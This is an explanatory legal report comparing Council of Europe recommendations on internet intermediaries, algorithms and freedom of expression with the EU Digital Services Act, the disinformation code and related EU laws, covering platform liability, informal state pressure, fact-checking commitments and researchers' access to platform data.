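# Council of Europe recommendations on platforms and algorithms compared with the EU Digital Services Act and AI Act

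## The Council of Europe, the European Union and the legal force of their texts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted non-binding recommendations on internet intermediaries in 2018, on algorithmic systems in 2020 and on digital technologies and freedom of expression in 2022. The European Union (EU), whose 27 member states share a single market and a body of law, then adopted binding laws on many of the same subjects, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 and the AI Act of 2024. Judging whether either organisation borrowed from the other requires some knowledge of how each makes its texts and what legal force those texts have.

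The Council of Europe is based in Strasbourg. Newcomers often confuse it with the EU, which uses the same flag, or with the European Council, the EU institution in which heads of state and government meet. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention), whose Article 10 protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights, also in Strasbourg, rules on complaints that a state has breached the Convention. The Council of Europe has 46 members: the 27 EU states and 19 others, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. It had 47 when IP-Watch (2018) reported the first of the recommendations, before Russia's expulsion in 2022.

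The EU can legislate directly. The European Commission, its executive, proposes a regulation, and the European Parliament and ministers from the member governments amend and adopt it. The regulation then applies in all 27 states without national laws to implement it. But the EU has no legal basis for regulating the media to protect freedom of expression, as Umek and van Drunen explain in *European Media Policy Grounded in Fundamental Rights*, a book chapter on the links between the two organisations. Most of the EU's new laws in this field therefore rest on its power over the internal market. Even where the two organisations set out similar duties, the Council of Europe bases them on Article 10 and the EU on the regulation of cross-border services.

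### How a recommendation is made

The Committee of Ministers is the Council of Europe's decision-making body. Under the Statute, it consists of the foreign ministers or their alternates, and each state has one vote. It leaves the preparatory work on media and digital matters to the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI), to which governments send officials from ministries and media regulators.

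A temporary committee of experts, one level below the CDMSI, drafts the text. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society* (2025) set out the membership of one such committee, which is now working on media pluralism online. It has seven state representatives designated by the CDMSI and six independent experts appointed by the Secretary General. The experts' draft goes to the CDMSI, which meets twice a year and, under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), decides by two-thirds of the votes cast. The Committee of Ministers then adopts the text. The most recent example is the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)4* (2026), on online safety and the empowerment of users and content creators. An expert committee worked on it through 2024 and 2025, and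 the ministers' deputies adopted it on 8 April 2026.

The committees meet in private, but the 2021 resolution makes their documents public by default. Anyone tracing influence can therefore often compare successive drafts.

### The texts under comparison

The earliest of these recommendations is the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)2*, adopted on 7 March 2018. It concerns internet intermediaries, meaning services that connect users or that carry, store, rank or find content made by others. IP-Watch counted some 60 detailed obligations and suggestions for governments in it. The April 2020 recommendation deals with the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems, meaning software that sorts, infers, recommends or decides, whether or not it learns. The April 2022 recommendation deals with the impacts of digital technologies on freedom of expression. The Council of Europe's *Steering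 Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI) and expert committees* lists it among the work of the committee's 2020–2021 mandate. All three recommendations address the governments of member states but also contain guidance for companies.

The EU's laws apply directly to companies. The DSA, of 19 October 2022, sets duties for online intermediaries. The strictest apply to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission. These platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning serious effects of their services on matters such as fundamental rights, elections or public health. The AI Act, of June 2024, places duties on those who develop, supply or use AI systems and models, with heavier duties where the risk is greater.

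The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation (the disinformation code) falls between law and recommendation. Platforms, advertising businesses and other signatories commit to it voluntarily. It dates from 2018, its signatories strengthened it in 2022, and it became a recognised code of conduct under the DSA in 2025.

### What force a recommendation has

Recommendations do not bind member states, according to the Council of Europe's *Information on Committee of Ministers' adopted texts*. However, the Statute allows the Committee of Ministers to ask governments what action they have taken on them. Some states have attached declarations to recommendations, as they might to a treaty, but the practice has remained rare. The Council of Europe's *Roundtable on Regulation in the 21st Century* mentions such declarations on a 2002 text about family reunification and warns that wider use could undermine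 the authority of recommendations. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the recommendations do not apply to it.

No one systematically checks whether states comply. According to Umek and van Drunen, follow-up consists of self-assessment questionnaires, thematic discussions and exchanges of experience. They think it reasonable to assume that states whose democratic institutions are under strain implement the standards poorly. The CDMSI has a standing instruction to follow the implementation of its non-binding texts, but in practice it follows only some of them. In June 2026 it was reviewing the 2022 recommendation on hate speech and surveying governments by questionnaire on defamation and abusive lawsuits.

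A recommendation can still acquire legal weight through the European Court of Human Rights. The court regularly refers to recommendations when it interprets the Convention, and it clarified their status as interpretative tools in *Manole and Others v. Moldova*, a 2009 judgment about public service broadcasting. Once the court has adopted part of a recommendation in its interpretation of Article 10, that part carries the authority of the court's case law.

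The Strasbourg court's reading of the Convention then passes into EU law through the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, rights that correspond to Convention rights have the same meaning and scope, although EU law may protect them further. The EU's Court of Justice held in *TU and RE v Google* (2022) that the Charter right to freedom of expression must therefore be read in line with Article 10 of the Convention as the Strasbourg court interprets it. Judges must interpret EU legislation in conformity with the Charter, so wording from a recommendation could eventually affect how a court applies, for example, the DSA's open-ended duty to reduce risks to fundamental rights.

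This route is indirect, and it carries over only what the Strasbourg court has taken up. Umek and van Drunen note that the court's judgments take comparatively long and that much of its case law on digital media still concerns individual users, forum operators and the blocking of websites. The Court of Justice has sometimes cited recommendations directly. In a 2020 case, it used a 2003 recommendation on the detention of asylum seekers to determine what "detention" means. Such references are rare, and Umek and van Drunen suspect that the judges simply used the most practical source available.

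### Channels between the two organisations

The Council of Europe and the EU signed a memorandum of understanding on 11 May 2007, as Agence Europe reported in *Cooperation between EU and Council of Europe is timidly reactivated* (2007). In paragraph 17, the EU recognises the Council of Europe as "the Europe-wide reference source for human rights" and undertakes to cite its relevant norms in EU documents. Other commitments are weaker, as each side will acknowledge the other's standard-setting "as appropriate" (paragraph 12) and consult the other early "to the extent necessary" (paragraph 25). The promise of coherence in paragraph 19 covers conventions but not recommendations.

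The memorandum is not legally binding, and the absence of a citation in an EU law is weak evidence of whether its drafters used a Council of Europe text. It would be good evidence that they had not if the EU kept strictly to paragraph 17. But Umek and van Drunen found that, of the EU laws they examined, including the DSA, only the regulation on political advertising links directly to Council of Europe standards in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles.

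The EU can also influence Council of Europe texts. The Commission, representing the EU, may attend meetings of the CDMSI and its expert committees and propose wording, but it has no vote. Under the 2021 rules, the committee can vote on such a proposal only if a member state sponsors it. A sponsor should not be hard to find, since 27 of the 46 member states are also in the EU. If all 46 states vote, a two-thirds majority requires 31 votes, four more than the EU states have.

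The Council of Europe's *29th Plenary meeting* (2026), the report of the CDMSI's session of 17–19 June 2026, gives an example of how this works in practice. Two Commission officials attended, one from DSA enforcement and the other from DG Connect, the department responsible for digital policy. The DG Connect official presented the EU's media legislation and the planned review of its audiovisual directive, and the discussion that followed was partly about the need for regular co-operation between the two organisations.

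At the same session the CDMSI discussed early outlines of a recommendation on media pluralism online and a guidance note for media regulators dealing with platforms, both due by the end of 2027. The guidance note is planned to cover "platform governance and systemic risks", wording close to that of the DSA. Members, participants and observers had until 15 July to comment on both outlines. The Commission therefore had an opportunity to shape them, but the report records no wording that it proposed.

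### The case for closer ties, and the Media Freedom Act

Umek and van Drunen want these links to be much stronger, partly for the sake of consistency. The Convention binds every EU member state, so EU law that conflicted with it would force those states to choose between two sets of obligations. Umek and van Drunen concede that this reasoning does not extend to recommendations, which create no such conflict unless the Strasbourg court has adopted them.

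The argument for using recommendations is practical. The DSA requires large platforms to address risks to media pluralism but does not settle which measures are appropriate in a given case, and the Commission staff who judge the result have to build expertise on many subjects besides speech. Council of Europe recommendations already contain detailed guidance on some of these questions, written by specialists and agreed among governments. Using it would give EU authorities a tested starting point and give the recommendations the practical effect they now lack. Umek and van Drunen propose citing the standards in recitals, seconding Council of Europe staff to the Commission and giving the organisation observer status on the EU's regulatory boards.

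The proposals leave political considerations aside, but the history of television regulation shows how much those can matter. In 2009 the Council of Europe began revising its convention on cross-border television to match the EU's updated directive. The European Commission asserted that the EU had exclusive competence over most of the subject, and the negotiations stopped. If EU officials still need secondments and new agreements to become familiar with Council of Europe standards, as the proposals imply, we cannot assume that they worked from those standards when they drafted the DSA.

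Umek and van Drunen's example of influence the EU has acknowledged is the European Media Freedom Act, a law on media independence. The Commission proposed it in September 2022, and the EU adopted it as *Regulation (EU) 2024/1083* on 11 April 2024. Umek and van Drunen report that the Commission wrote in its explanatory memorandum that the proposal "builds on" Council of Europe recommendations on media pluralism and on the governance of public service media. The Act's content partly supports this. Article 5, on public service media, corresponds in substance to Council of Europe standards on independence, remit and governance. The EU previously had little in this area beyond its state aid rules and a treaty protocol on funding.

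However, the phrase should not be given too much importance. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) also uses the milder "in line with" for the recommendation on public service media. The European Commission's *European Media Freedom Act*, a public announcement of the proposal, describes the law as also building on the DSA, the Digital Markets Act and the disinformation code. The EU also borrowed selectively. The Council of Europe defines media by their contribution to the public interest, whereas a central element of the EU's definition is the provision of a professional, commercial service. Critics also argued that the proposal fell below Convention standards on the surveillance of journalists.

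### Testing a claim of influence

The strongest evidence that one text influenced another is an express citation, though its weight depends on where it appears. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers mentions the corresponding Council of Europe recommendation in a recital, so the reference is part of the adopted law and can guide its interpretation. In a 2020 case, an adviser to the Court of Justice treated Council of Europe guidelines on forced return as relevant to an EU directive because a recital referred to them. A mention in an explanatory memorandum, as with the Media Freedom Act, shows what the Commission was considering when it made its proposal, but the memorandum is not part of the law. Even a mention in a recital cannot prove that the articles would have been different without the source.

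Borrowing is also a serious possibility when a provision is missing from one draft but appears in the next, after the other organisation has published a similar provision or commented on the text. It is more likely if the wording matches closely, and less likely if governments, companies or campaigners were asking for the same change at the time.

Shared participants are weaker evidence of influence, because attending a meeting shows only that someone had access to the discussion. An official or expert who worked on both texts could have carried an idea from one to the other, and the Commission's seat in the CDMSI gives it a standing opportunity to do so.

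Similarity between two texts, or the fact that one came first, is the weakest evidence of influence. The order of dates cannot establish influence, because both texts may draw on a common source. It can only rule influence out, when one text was adopted before anyone had begun to write the other. Article 10 of the Convention, for example, allows a state to restrict expression only by law and only where this is necessary in a democratic society, and the Charter brings the same standard into EU law. Drafters in Strasbourg and Brussels could therefore each call for content removal to be lawful and proportionate without having read the other's work.

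Parallel drafting also makes texts similar. The EU's television directive and the Council of Europe's television convention, both of 1989, were drafted at the same time and converged in their topics and partly in their wording, although one was meant to build a common market and the other to protect the free flow of information. Similarity starts to count as evidence only where the texts share something that the common source lacks, such as an unusual term, a particular threshold or the same list in the same order.

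## Platform duties in the 2018 recommendation and the Digital Services Act

The Council of Europe's 2018 recommendation has two parts. One sets out how governments should treat internet intermediaries, and the other lists responsibilities that governments should try to ensure the companies meet. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) turns most of the company responsibilities into binding law but covers much less of the advice to governments.

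| Subject | 2018 recommendation | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for users' content | 1.3.7: none, unless a service that stores content learns it is illegal and fails to act expeditiously | Articles 4–6: the same rule, with separate conditions for carrying, caching and hosting |
| General monitoring | 1.3.5: states should not require it, directly or indirectly | Article 8: no general obligation to monitor or to look for illegal activity |
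| State orders | 1.3.2: from a court or an independent authority under judicial review, with exceptions | Article 9: from a judicial or administrative authority, with minimum contents |
| Notices of illegal content | 1.3.7: enough information to act on, and no incentive to remove legal content | Article 16: an electronic reporting system and a reply to the person reporting |
| Reasons and appeals | 2.3.3 and 2.5: notice to the user, impartial review, access to courts | Articles 17, 20 and 21: statement of reasons, free internal complaint, certified outside body |
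| Transparency | 2.2: clear terms, information about algorithms, regular reports | Articles 14, 15, 24 and 27: clear terms, yearly reports, explanation of recommender systems |

The 2018 recommendation and the Digital Services Act are nearly the same on liability and monitoring. Under both, a video site is not liable for an illegal video it does not know about. Once it knows, it must act expeditiously or lose this protection, and other law then determines whether it is liable. Both texts also protect a platform that moderates on its own initiative (paragraph 1.3.3 and Article 7).

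Any such rule could lead a cautious platform to remove whatever anyone complains about. The recommendation warns governments against "inappropriately short timeframes" for removal. The DSA sets no fixed deadline for removal, and under Article 16 a notice counts as giving a platform knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

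The DSA's procedural rules are far more exact than the recommendation's. The recommendation calls for complaints to be handled "without unwarranted delays", while the DSA gives users at least six months to complain and forbids platforms from using software alone to decide complaints. But the recommendation goes further in some areas, calling on companies to involve users and human rights groups in drafting their terms of service, and to give moderators training and enough time to assess content. It also opposes terms that force users into foreign courts or compulsory arbitration, a subject the DSA leaves largely to other EU law on consumer contracts and jurisdiction.

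### Orders and informal pressure

Paragraph 1.1.1 of the recommendation says states should not pressure intermediaries "through non-legal means". This practice, often called jawboning, can be as simple as an official asking a platform to take something down and mentioning that new regulation is under discussion. If the platform complies, there may be no official decision for a court to review.

The DSA contains no such rule. The power to order removals must come from other EU or national law, not from Article 9. Article 9 requires an order to state its legal basis and reasons, identify the content and explain how to challenge the order. The issuing authority need not be independent of the government, so a ministry can issue orders if national law allows it. The Council of Europe would permit orders from a non-independent authority only for content that is illegal whatever the context, such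 as child sexual abuse material, or where urgent measures meet the conditions of Article 10 of the Convention.

The legal gap is narrower than it looks, because a removal that officials brought about without a legal basis could already breach Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In practice, it is hard to find out that officials were involved. The recommendation asks states to publish the number, nature and legal basis of the restrictions they have obtained through requests to intermediaries. Under Article 55 of the DSA, national regulators report the number of formal orders but not of informal requests.

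### Company size, regulators and fines

Under paragraphs 2.1.2 and 2.1.4 of the recommendation, every intermediary, whatever its size, should regularly assess how its policies, products and services affect human rights. It should do so as openly as possible and act on the findings. The effort may vary with the severity of the possible harm.

The DSA instead sorts companies mainly by size. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt from the yearly reports and the appeal system. If they host content, they must still accept notices and give reasons for removals. Only very large platforms and search engines must assess systemic risks. A small forum that hosts harassment campaigns therefore doesn't have this duty under the DSA, but would have it under the recommendation. However, nobody checks whether small firms follow the recommendation,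 and many have probably never heard of it.

The Commission enforces the DSA's strictest duties, which apply to the largest services. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators supervise most other services. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The recommendation creates no regulator or penalties. It accepts that states will impose sanctions but warns that disproportionate ones lead companies to restrict lawful content (1.3.6).

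### A removed video under both texts

Suppose a user in an EU country posts a video accusing ministry officials of corruption. The ministry reports it as defamatory through the platform's ordinary reporting form, and the platform removes it.

Under the recommendation, the ministry's request needs a basis in law, a legitimate aim and a proportionate purpose. The ministry must also have assessed for itself that the video is illegal. To demand removal, it must go to a court or an independent authority. The exception for content that is illegal in any context does not apply, because defamation depends on what was said and whether it was true.

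Under the DSA, the ministry may use the reporting form like anyone else. Its report does not oblige the platform to remove the video. A platform can seldom recognise defamation without detailed legal analysis, so it could often leave the video up without losing its protection from liability. But it has little reason to take that risk for one user's video, and the DSA does not stop it from removing the video under its own terms.

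The platform must then send the user a statement of reasons under Article 17. The statement gives the legal or contractual ground, whether a notice prompted the decision, whether software was involved and how to appeal. It names the sender of the notice only where "strictly necessary", so the user may never learn that it was the ministry. If the ministry had issued a formal order, Article 9 would have required the platform to tell the user about it. An informal report can therefore be harder to trace than an order, although it carries fewer safeguards.

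The recommendation is only slightly better on this point. Under it, the user and the public should know what the platform restricted and on what legal basis, unless disclosure would interfere with a police investigation. It does not expressly require the platform to say who complained.

To get the video back, the user can complain to the platform free of charge and can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. That body should normally decide within 90 days, free or for a nominal fee, but its decision does not bind the platform. The user may go to court at any stage. The DSA guarantees neither the internal complaint nor the outside body if the platform is a small firm. The Council of Europe expects every intermediary to offer some impartial review, and the possible remedies include restoration, an apology or compensation.

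None of these DSA appeals is against the ministry, so the user would have to challenge its conduct in the national courts and, if that failed, in the European Court of Human Rights. Under the recommendation, states should guarantee such a remedy, but the user first has to discover what the ministry did.

### Whether the 2018 text shaped the DSA

The 2018 recommendation came early enough to influence the DSA, which the Commission proposed in December 2020, but the DSA's citations do not show that it did. Umek and van Drunen found no direct link to Council of Europe standards in the DSA, though their finding concerns the law itself, not the Commission's proposal or impact assessment. The DSA's recitals do cite another non-binding document, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, on which the 2018 recommendation also relies.

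The rules on liability and monitoring in the 2018 recommendation and the DSA have an obvious common source in the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000, which already protected services that carry, cache or host other people's content. The DSA cites the directive in its first recital as the existing legal framework and takes over its Articles 12 to 15 with some additions. The directive required hosts to act "expeditiously" once they knew of illegal content, and it ruled out a "general obligation" to monitor what services "transmit or store". All three expressions appear in both the recommendation and the DSA.

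On these rules, the recommendation follows a formula that an EU directive had made law almost 18 years earlier. Its preamble lists more than a dozen earlier Council of Europe texts but not the directive, so here too a missing citation is weak evidence against influence.

The Council of Europe's recommendation is more likely to have influenced the duties to give reasons, hear complaints and explain rankings, because the directive did not contain them. But the EU had closer models for these duties too. On 1 March 2018, six days before the Council of Europe adopted its text, the Commission issued its own recommendation on illegal content. It asked hosting services to tell users about removals, let them contest the decision and publish reports, and it encouraged out-of-court settlement of disputes.

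A 2019 EU regulation on platforms' dealings with business users then made several of these duties binding. It required platforms to give businesses reasons for suspending them, run an internal complaints system and disclose the "main parameters" that determine rankings. The DSA lists this regulation in recital 10, and its Article 27 uses the same phrase for recommender systems. The 2018 recommendation uses "criteria" instead, which suggests that the DSA's wording came from an EU source.

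The 2018 recommendation probably had little effect on the content of the DSA. Some of its most distinctive provisions are missing from the DSA, including the ban on informal pressure and the impact assessment for every company. The DSA rule it is most likely to have influenced is Article 14(4), which requires platforms to have due regard to users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms. The e-Commerce Directive had no such rule, and the Council of Europe had asked for something similar, but so had others, including the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression in 2018.

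### What the 2026 recommendation took from the DSA

The DSA's influence on the Council of Europe is much easier to show. The Council of Europe's *Online Safety and Empowerment of Users and Content Creators* (2026) contains the recommendation adopted in April 2026 and an explanatory memorandum. According to the Council of Europe's *Approval of Key Instrument on Online Safety and Empowerment* (2025), the CDMSI approved the draft on 3 December 2025. This was more than three years after the EU adopted the DSA.

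The memorandum repeatedly cites the DSA, including its use of user numbers to identify the largest platforms and its rules on publishing risk assessments, giving reasons and settling disputes out of court. It usually presents these provisions as examples, often beside the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023. For the rules on monitoring, state orders and liability, it refers back to the 2018 recommendation, and a footnote on liability also cites the DSA.

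In 2018 the Council of Europe called for impact assessments from every intermediary. Its 2026 recommendation asks states to require risk assessments from "platforms of significant influence" and to exempt micro and small platforms from certain other duties. The 2026 memorandum traces this graduated approach to the 2018 text, which said that the means could vary with a service's impact. Even so, limiting the mandatory assessment to the most influential platforms is much closer to the DSA.

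Paragraph 51 of the 2026 text calls for measures against users who repeatedly spread "manifestly" unlawful content and against people who repeatedly submit "manifestly incorrect or unfounded notices". Article 23 of the DSA covers the same two kinds of abuse together, in similar words, and the 2018 recommendation has no equivalent. The memorandum does not cite the DSA at this point, but a shared commitment to human rights does not explain such a specific match.

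MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, also described the new text as inspired by the DSA and the British act, though it wrongly attributed the decision to ministers of EU member states. Bennett (2026), in *The Council of Europe Shows What Good Platform Regulation Looks Like*, wrote that the recommendation "borrows much" from recent European laws and called its treatment of large platforms an obvious nod to the DSA.

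Bennett, who used to lead international online safety work at the British regulator Ofcom, discloses "minor contributions" to the expert committee that drafted the recommendation. That involvement gives Bennett some inside knowledge and a reason to praise the text. Bennett's admission of borrowing is therefore more persuasive than the claim that the recommendation deserves to become an international model.

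Bennett argues mainly that the DSA puts safety and accountability first, whereas the recommendation starts from giving users more control. One example of such control is "middleware", third-party tools that select or moderate what a user sees on a platform. A user might choose a feed that favours verified journalism, or one that a local group has designed. The DSA only requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling.

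Bennett describes the recommendation as calling on large platforms to facilitate such tools, but paragraph 73 recommends only that states "explore options" for opening the most influential platforms to the tools. The memorandum mentions several unsolved problems, including echo chambers and how to divide liability between the platform and the toolmaker.

The DSA also partly covers collective redress, another of Bennett's examples. The Council of Europe says states "can grant" professional user groups a right of collective action, along with funding, priority appeals and better technical access. The DSA already lets users authorise non-profit bodies to act for them and gives complaints from those bodies priority. It also added its own rules to those covered by the EU's directive on representative actions, which lets approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers. The funding and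 technical access are clearer additions to the DSA.

The 2026 text departs further from the DSA on state pressure. It repeats the 2018 rule, extends it to pressure on content creators, and adds that intermediaries and users should have a remedy. A notice should not have the force of an order merely because a public authority sent it. The memorandum also says that users should learn what triggered a removal, including any request from the state. In the example of the corruption video, the user would have learned of the ministry's request.

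The DSA may even conflict with the Council of Europe's memorandum over notices from the police. The DSA gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise, and its recitals allow police units to be among them. Under the memorandum, a public authority's notice counts as an order if the law obliges the platform to give it priority. Such an order should in principle come from a court or an independent authority, which a police unit is not.

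EU member states have limited freedom to act on these recommendations individually. According to recital 9, the DSA fully harmonises the rules for intermediary services, and member states should not add national requirements on the same matters. A national law that imposed middleware on platforms could conflict with this, so the change would probably have to be made at EU level. Governments can still restrain their own ministries, because the DSA largely leaves it to national law to determine who may order a removal. Council of Europe members outside the EU face no such limit unless they have accepted the DSA through other agreements.

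## Disinformation and researchers' access to data in the 2022 recommendation and EU rules

A false post can do harm without being illegal. A post claiming that drinking bleach cures an infection may put people in hospital, but in many countries no law forbids it, so the rules on illegal content don't settle what a platform should do about it. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)13 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2022), on digital technologies and freedom of expression, and the DSA's duties on systemic risk both cover such content.

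Under paragraph 1.1 of the recommendation, state regulation should restrict only illegal content. For lawful content that may infringe other human rights, states should look for responses that put safeguards ahead of restrictions. Paragraph 1.5 lists alternatives to removal that platforms can use, such as ranking a post lower, stopping it from earning money or adding a warning. Paragraph 1.6 directs regulators' attention to how platforms rank and moderate content, rather than to the content itself.

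Paragraph 4.7 is stricter, but it addresses platforms. Where the public is likely to suffer substantial harm, they should remove content that their own rules forbid and send corrections to a similar audience. A platform whose terms ban dangerous medical claims should therefore take down the bleach post, even though the government should not restrict it unless it is illegal. The Council of Europe's *Draft Recommendation of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (June 2021, misdated 2022 on its cover) gave "patently dangerous health misinformation" as an example. The final text omits the example and does not contain the word "disinformation".

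Under Articles 34 and 35 of the European Union's DSA, very large platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. Under Recital 84, they should consider information that is "not illegal" but contributes to these risks, including disinformation. The suggested measures resemble those in paragraph 1.5, such as cutting off advertising revenue or making authoritative sources more visible. Neither article requires platforms to remove lawful posts.

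Critics think the DSA still puts pressure on platforms to remove lawful posts. In *Thoughts on the DSA*, written shortly before the law's adoption, Mchangama, Alkiviadou and Mendiratta argue that platforms facing large fines will delete too much to be safe, often with software that cannot judge context. A government could then obtain removals it had no power to order. They cite a study of 2,400 Facebook comments that an algorithm had labelled hateful attacks, of which only 11 could be considered illegal under Danish law. The study suggests that much offensive speech is lawful, but it does not measure how much of it platforms remove because of regulation.

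The DSA partly addresses this criticism. Platforms must assess damage to freedom of expression as a risk, and recital 90 requires them to give it "special consideration" when they choose their measures. A platform that deleted lawful posts on a large scale would therefore have another risk to address. The negotiators also narrowed one of the passages that Mchangama and colleagues criticised. It had covered "social and financial well-being", but the adopted text refers only to physical and mental well-being.

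Whether the DSA is compatible with paragraph 1.1 depends largely on what the Commission penalises. Fining a platform for failing to test a ranking system would fit the recommendation's focus on processes, but fining it for leaving particular lawful posts online would come close to the restriction that paragraph 1.1 rules out.

### How the disinformation code works

The disinformation code turns the general duty to reduce risk into specific promises. The Transparency Centre's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) lists 42 signatories, including companies, fact-checkers and civil society groups. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), a Council of Europe body that follows media law, reports that the code has 43 commitments, with more detailed measures under them, and that any signatory may withdraw. Signatories choose which commitments to take on. Large platforms report on their progress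 twice a year, and a permanent task-force chaired by the Commission adapts the code.

The code's recognition under Article 45 of the DSA took effect on 1 July 2025. Independent auditors must now check every year whether very large platforms have kept the commitments they signed. If the auditors' opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will carry out their recommendations or justify not doing so. According to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*, the Commission also regards the code as a benchmark for judging compliance with Article 35.

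Signing the code does not prove compliance, but under recital 104 the Commission may take it into account if a platform refuses an invitation to participate without a proper explanation. This makes the code somewhat less voluntary. It also strengthens the objection about indirect pressure, because much of the disinformation the code covers is lawful.

The code's advertising commitments are more specific than anything in the recommendation. Signatories agree to stop disinformation from earning advertising money and to label political advertisements. The recommendation mentions demonetisation only as one available technique and has no rule on labelling political advertising.

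The two texts differ most on fact-checking. The code provides for platforms to use fact-checkers' work consistently across the EU and to make fair financial contributions to them. The recommendation does not mention fact-checkers, and the corrections in paragraph 4.7 come from "authoritative institutions". That could be a problem where the government controls those institutions. Paragraph 1.5 refers to sources that are both official and independent, but paragraph 4.7 does not repeat the independence requirement.

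The code includes commitments to give users better tools to identify and flag disinformation and to find reliable information. The recommendation puts more emphasis on digital education and on control over personal data, including an easy way to avoid profiling. Turning off profiling can have a broader effect than flagging individual posts because it can change everything a user sees.

### Withdrawals and narrower commitments

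Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023. eucrim's *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation* reports that Thierry Breton, the responsible commissioner, replied that fighting disinformation would become a legal obligation under the DSA that August. However, although the DSA requires X to reduce systemic risks, X does not have to use the code's methods.

Other companies stayed in the code but reduced their commitments. In January 2025, as the code was about to gain its new status, Google, YouTube and LinkedIn dropped their fact-checking commitments, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* adds that Microsoft halved the number of measures for each of its three services.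 Google, Microsoft and TikTok also dropped their commitments on political advertising, saying they did not accept it. Meta kept most of its fact-checking commitments but warned that it might review them, and TikTok made its own conditional on what other platforms did.

The companies, which include some of the code's largest signatories, cut these promises as the code was gaining legal weight and shortly before auditors could start checking them. The prospect of audits may have been one reason, although Meta's warning followed Mark Zuckerberg's 7 January announcement about the company's approach to fact-checking.

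There is also reason to doubt how well platforms keep their remaining promises. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) compared reports by Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries. The fact-checkers knew little about how their work affected the platforms' decisions. The survey cannot measure what platforms do internally, but it shows that the reporting system has not given fact-checkers the information they need. The EFCSN (2025), a European network of fact-checking organisations, criticised Google for planning to retire features based on ClaimReview, a labelling format that helps search engines find and display fact-checks.

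The code is still operating in late 2026. Signatories published their first reports under the DSA in March, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). QuotaClimat, a French group concerned with climate information, has joined at the Commission's invitation, as Torrente announced in October in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* (2026). The risk duties are also reaching more services, whether or not they sign the code. In August the European Union designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. The duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the company.

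### Researchers' access to platform data

Outsiders can't tell whether a platform has reduced a risk unless they can study what happens on it. Paragraphs 6.2 to 6.10 of the 2022 recommendation and Article 40 of the DSA therefore provide for researchers' access to platform data. The DSA has separate rules for data that anyone can see, such as public posts, and for data that only the company holds.

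| Step | 2022 recommendation | DSA, non-public data | DSA, public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | University researchers with ethics approval and no conflicting commercial or political interests; staff of accredited research organisations | Researchers at research organisations, including some civil society groups, who are independent of commercial interests | The same independence rule, but no affiliation needed |
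| Who vets | An independent scientific institution | The Digital Services Coordinator in the platform's country of establishment | No regulator; platforms have run their own application procedures |
| What data | Individual-level data, anonymised or, if necessary, pseudonymised | Data needed to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them | Publicly accessible data, in real time where technically possible |
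| Grounds for objection | Uses that may harm privacy or break the law | The platform lacks the data, or access would endanger security or confidential information | No list of grounds, but researchers must meet the conditions |

To get non-public data, a researcher applies to the coordinator, who checks that the conditions are met and sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change. If it does, it must propose another way of giving access or other data that would serve the same purpose, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days. Researchers must disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. They could use the data to find out how many people saw a post before the platform removed it.

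The Council of Europe's conditions are stricter than the DSA's in some respects. A researcher needs both ethics approval and scientific vetting, and political conflicts of interest count as well as commercial ones. However, platforms have no separate right to object on the grounds of trade secrets. The DSA recognises that objection but limits it. Under recital 97, a platform's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data needed for the research.

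The recommendation protects researchers more explicitly than the EU rules do. Under it, platforms should not interfere with the design, analysis or publication of a study, and researchers with ethics approval should not be liable for breaching a platform's terms of service. But researchers and their institutions should be jointly and severally liable if they process the data unlawfully, so a university could have to pay for all the damage, which might discourage some from taking part. Platforms that share data lawfully and with adequate safeguards should be immune from liability for the sharing itself.

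Article 40 left the technical conditions and procedures for sharing data to a delegated act, a supplementary law made by the Commission. The act had to ensure that data sharing complied with EU privacy law and protected trade secrets. The Commission adopted it in 2025, and the rules on non-public data took full effect that October. The rules on access to public data had applied since 2023, and the first major enforcement decision concerned them.

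### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The other breaches concerned X's blue checkmarks and its advertising repository. PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) describes this as the Commission's first non-compliance decision under that law.

Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, analysed the Commission's decision using a partly redacted copy that Republicans in the US Congress had published. Both work for projects that help researchers obtain platform data or campaign for such access, but the details they report come from the decision itself.

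For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission about only three employees who assessed them, all part-time. It often took more than a month to reply to applicants but expected them to answer its questions within two weeks.

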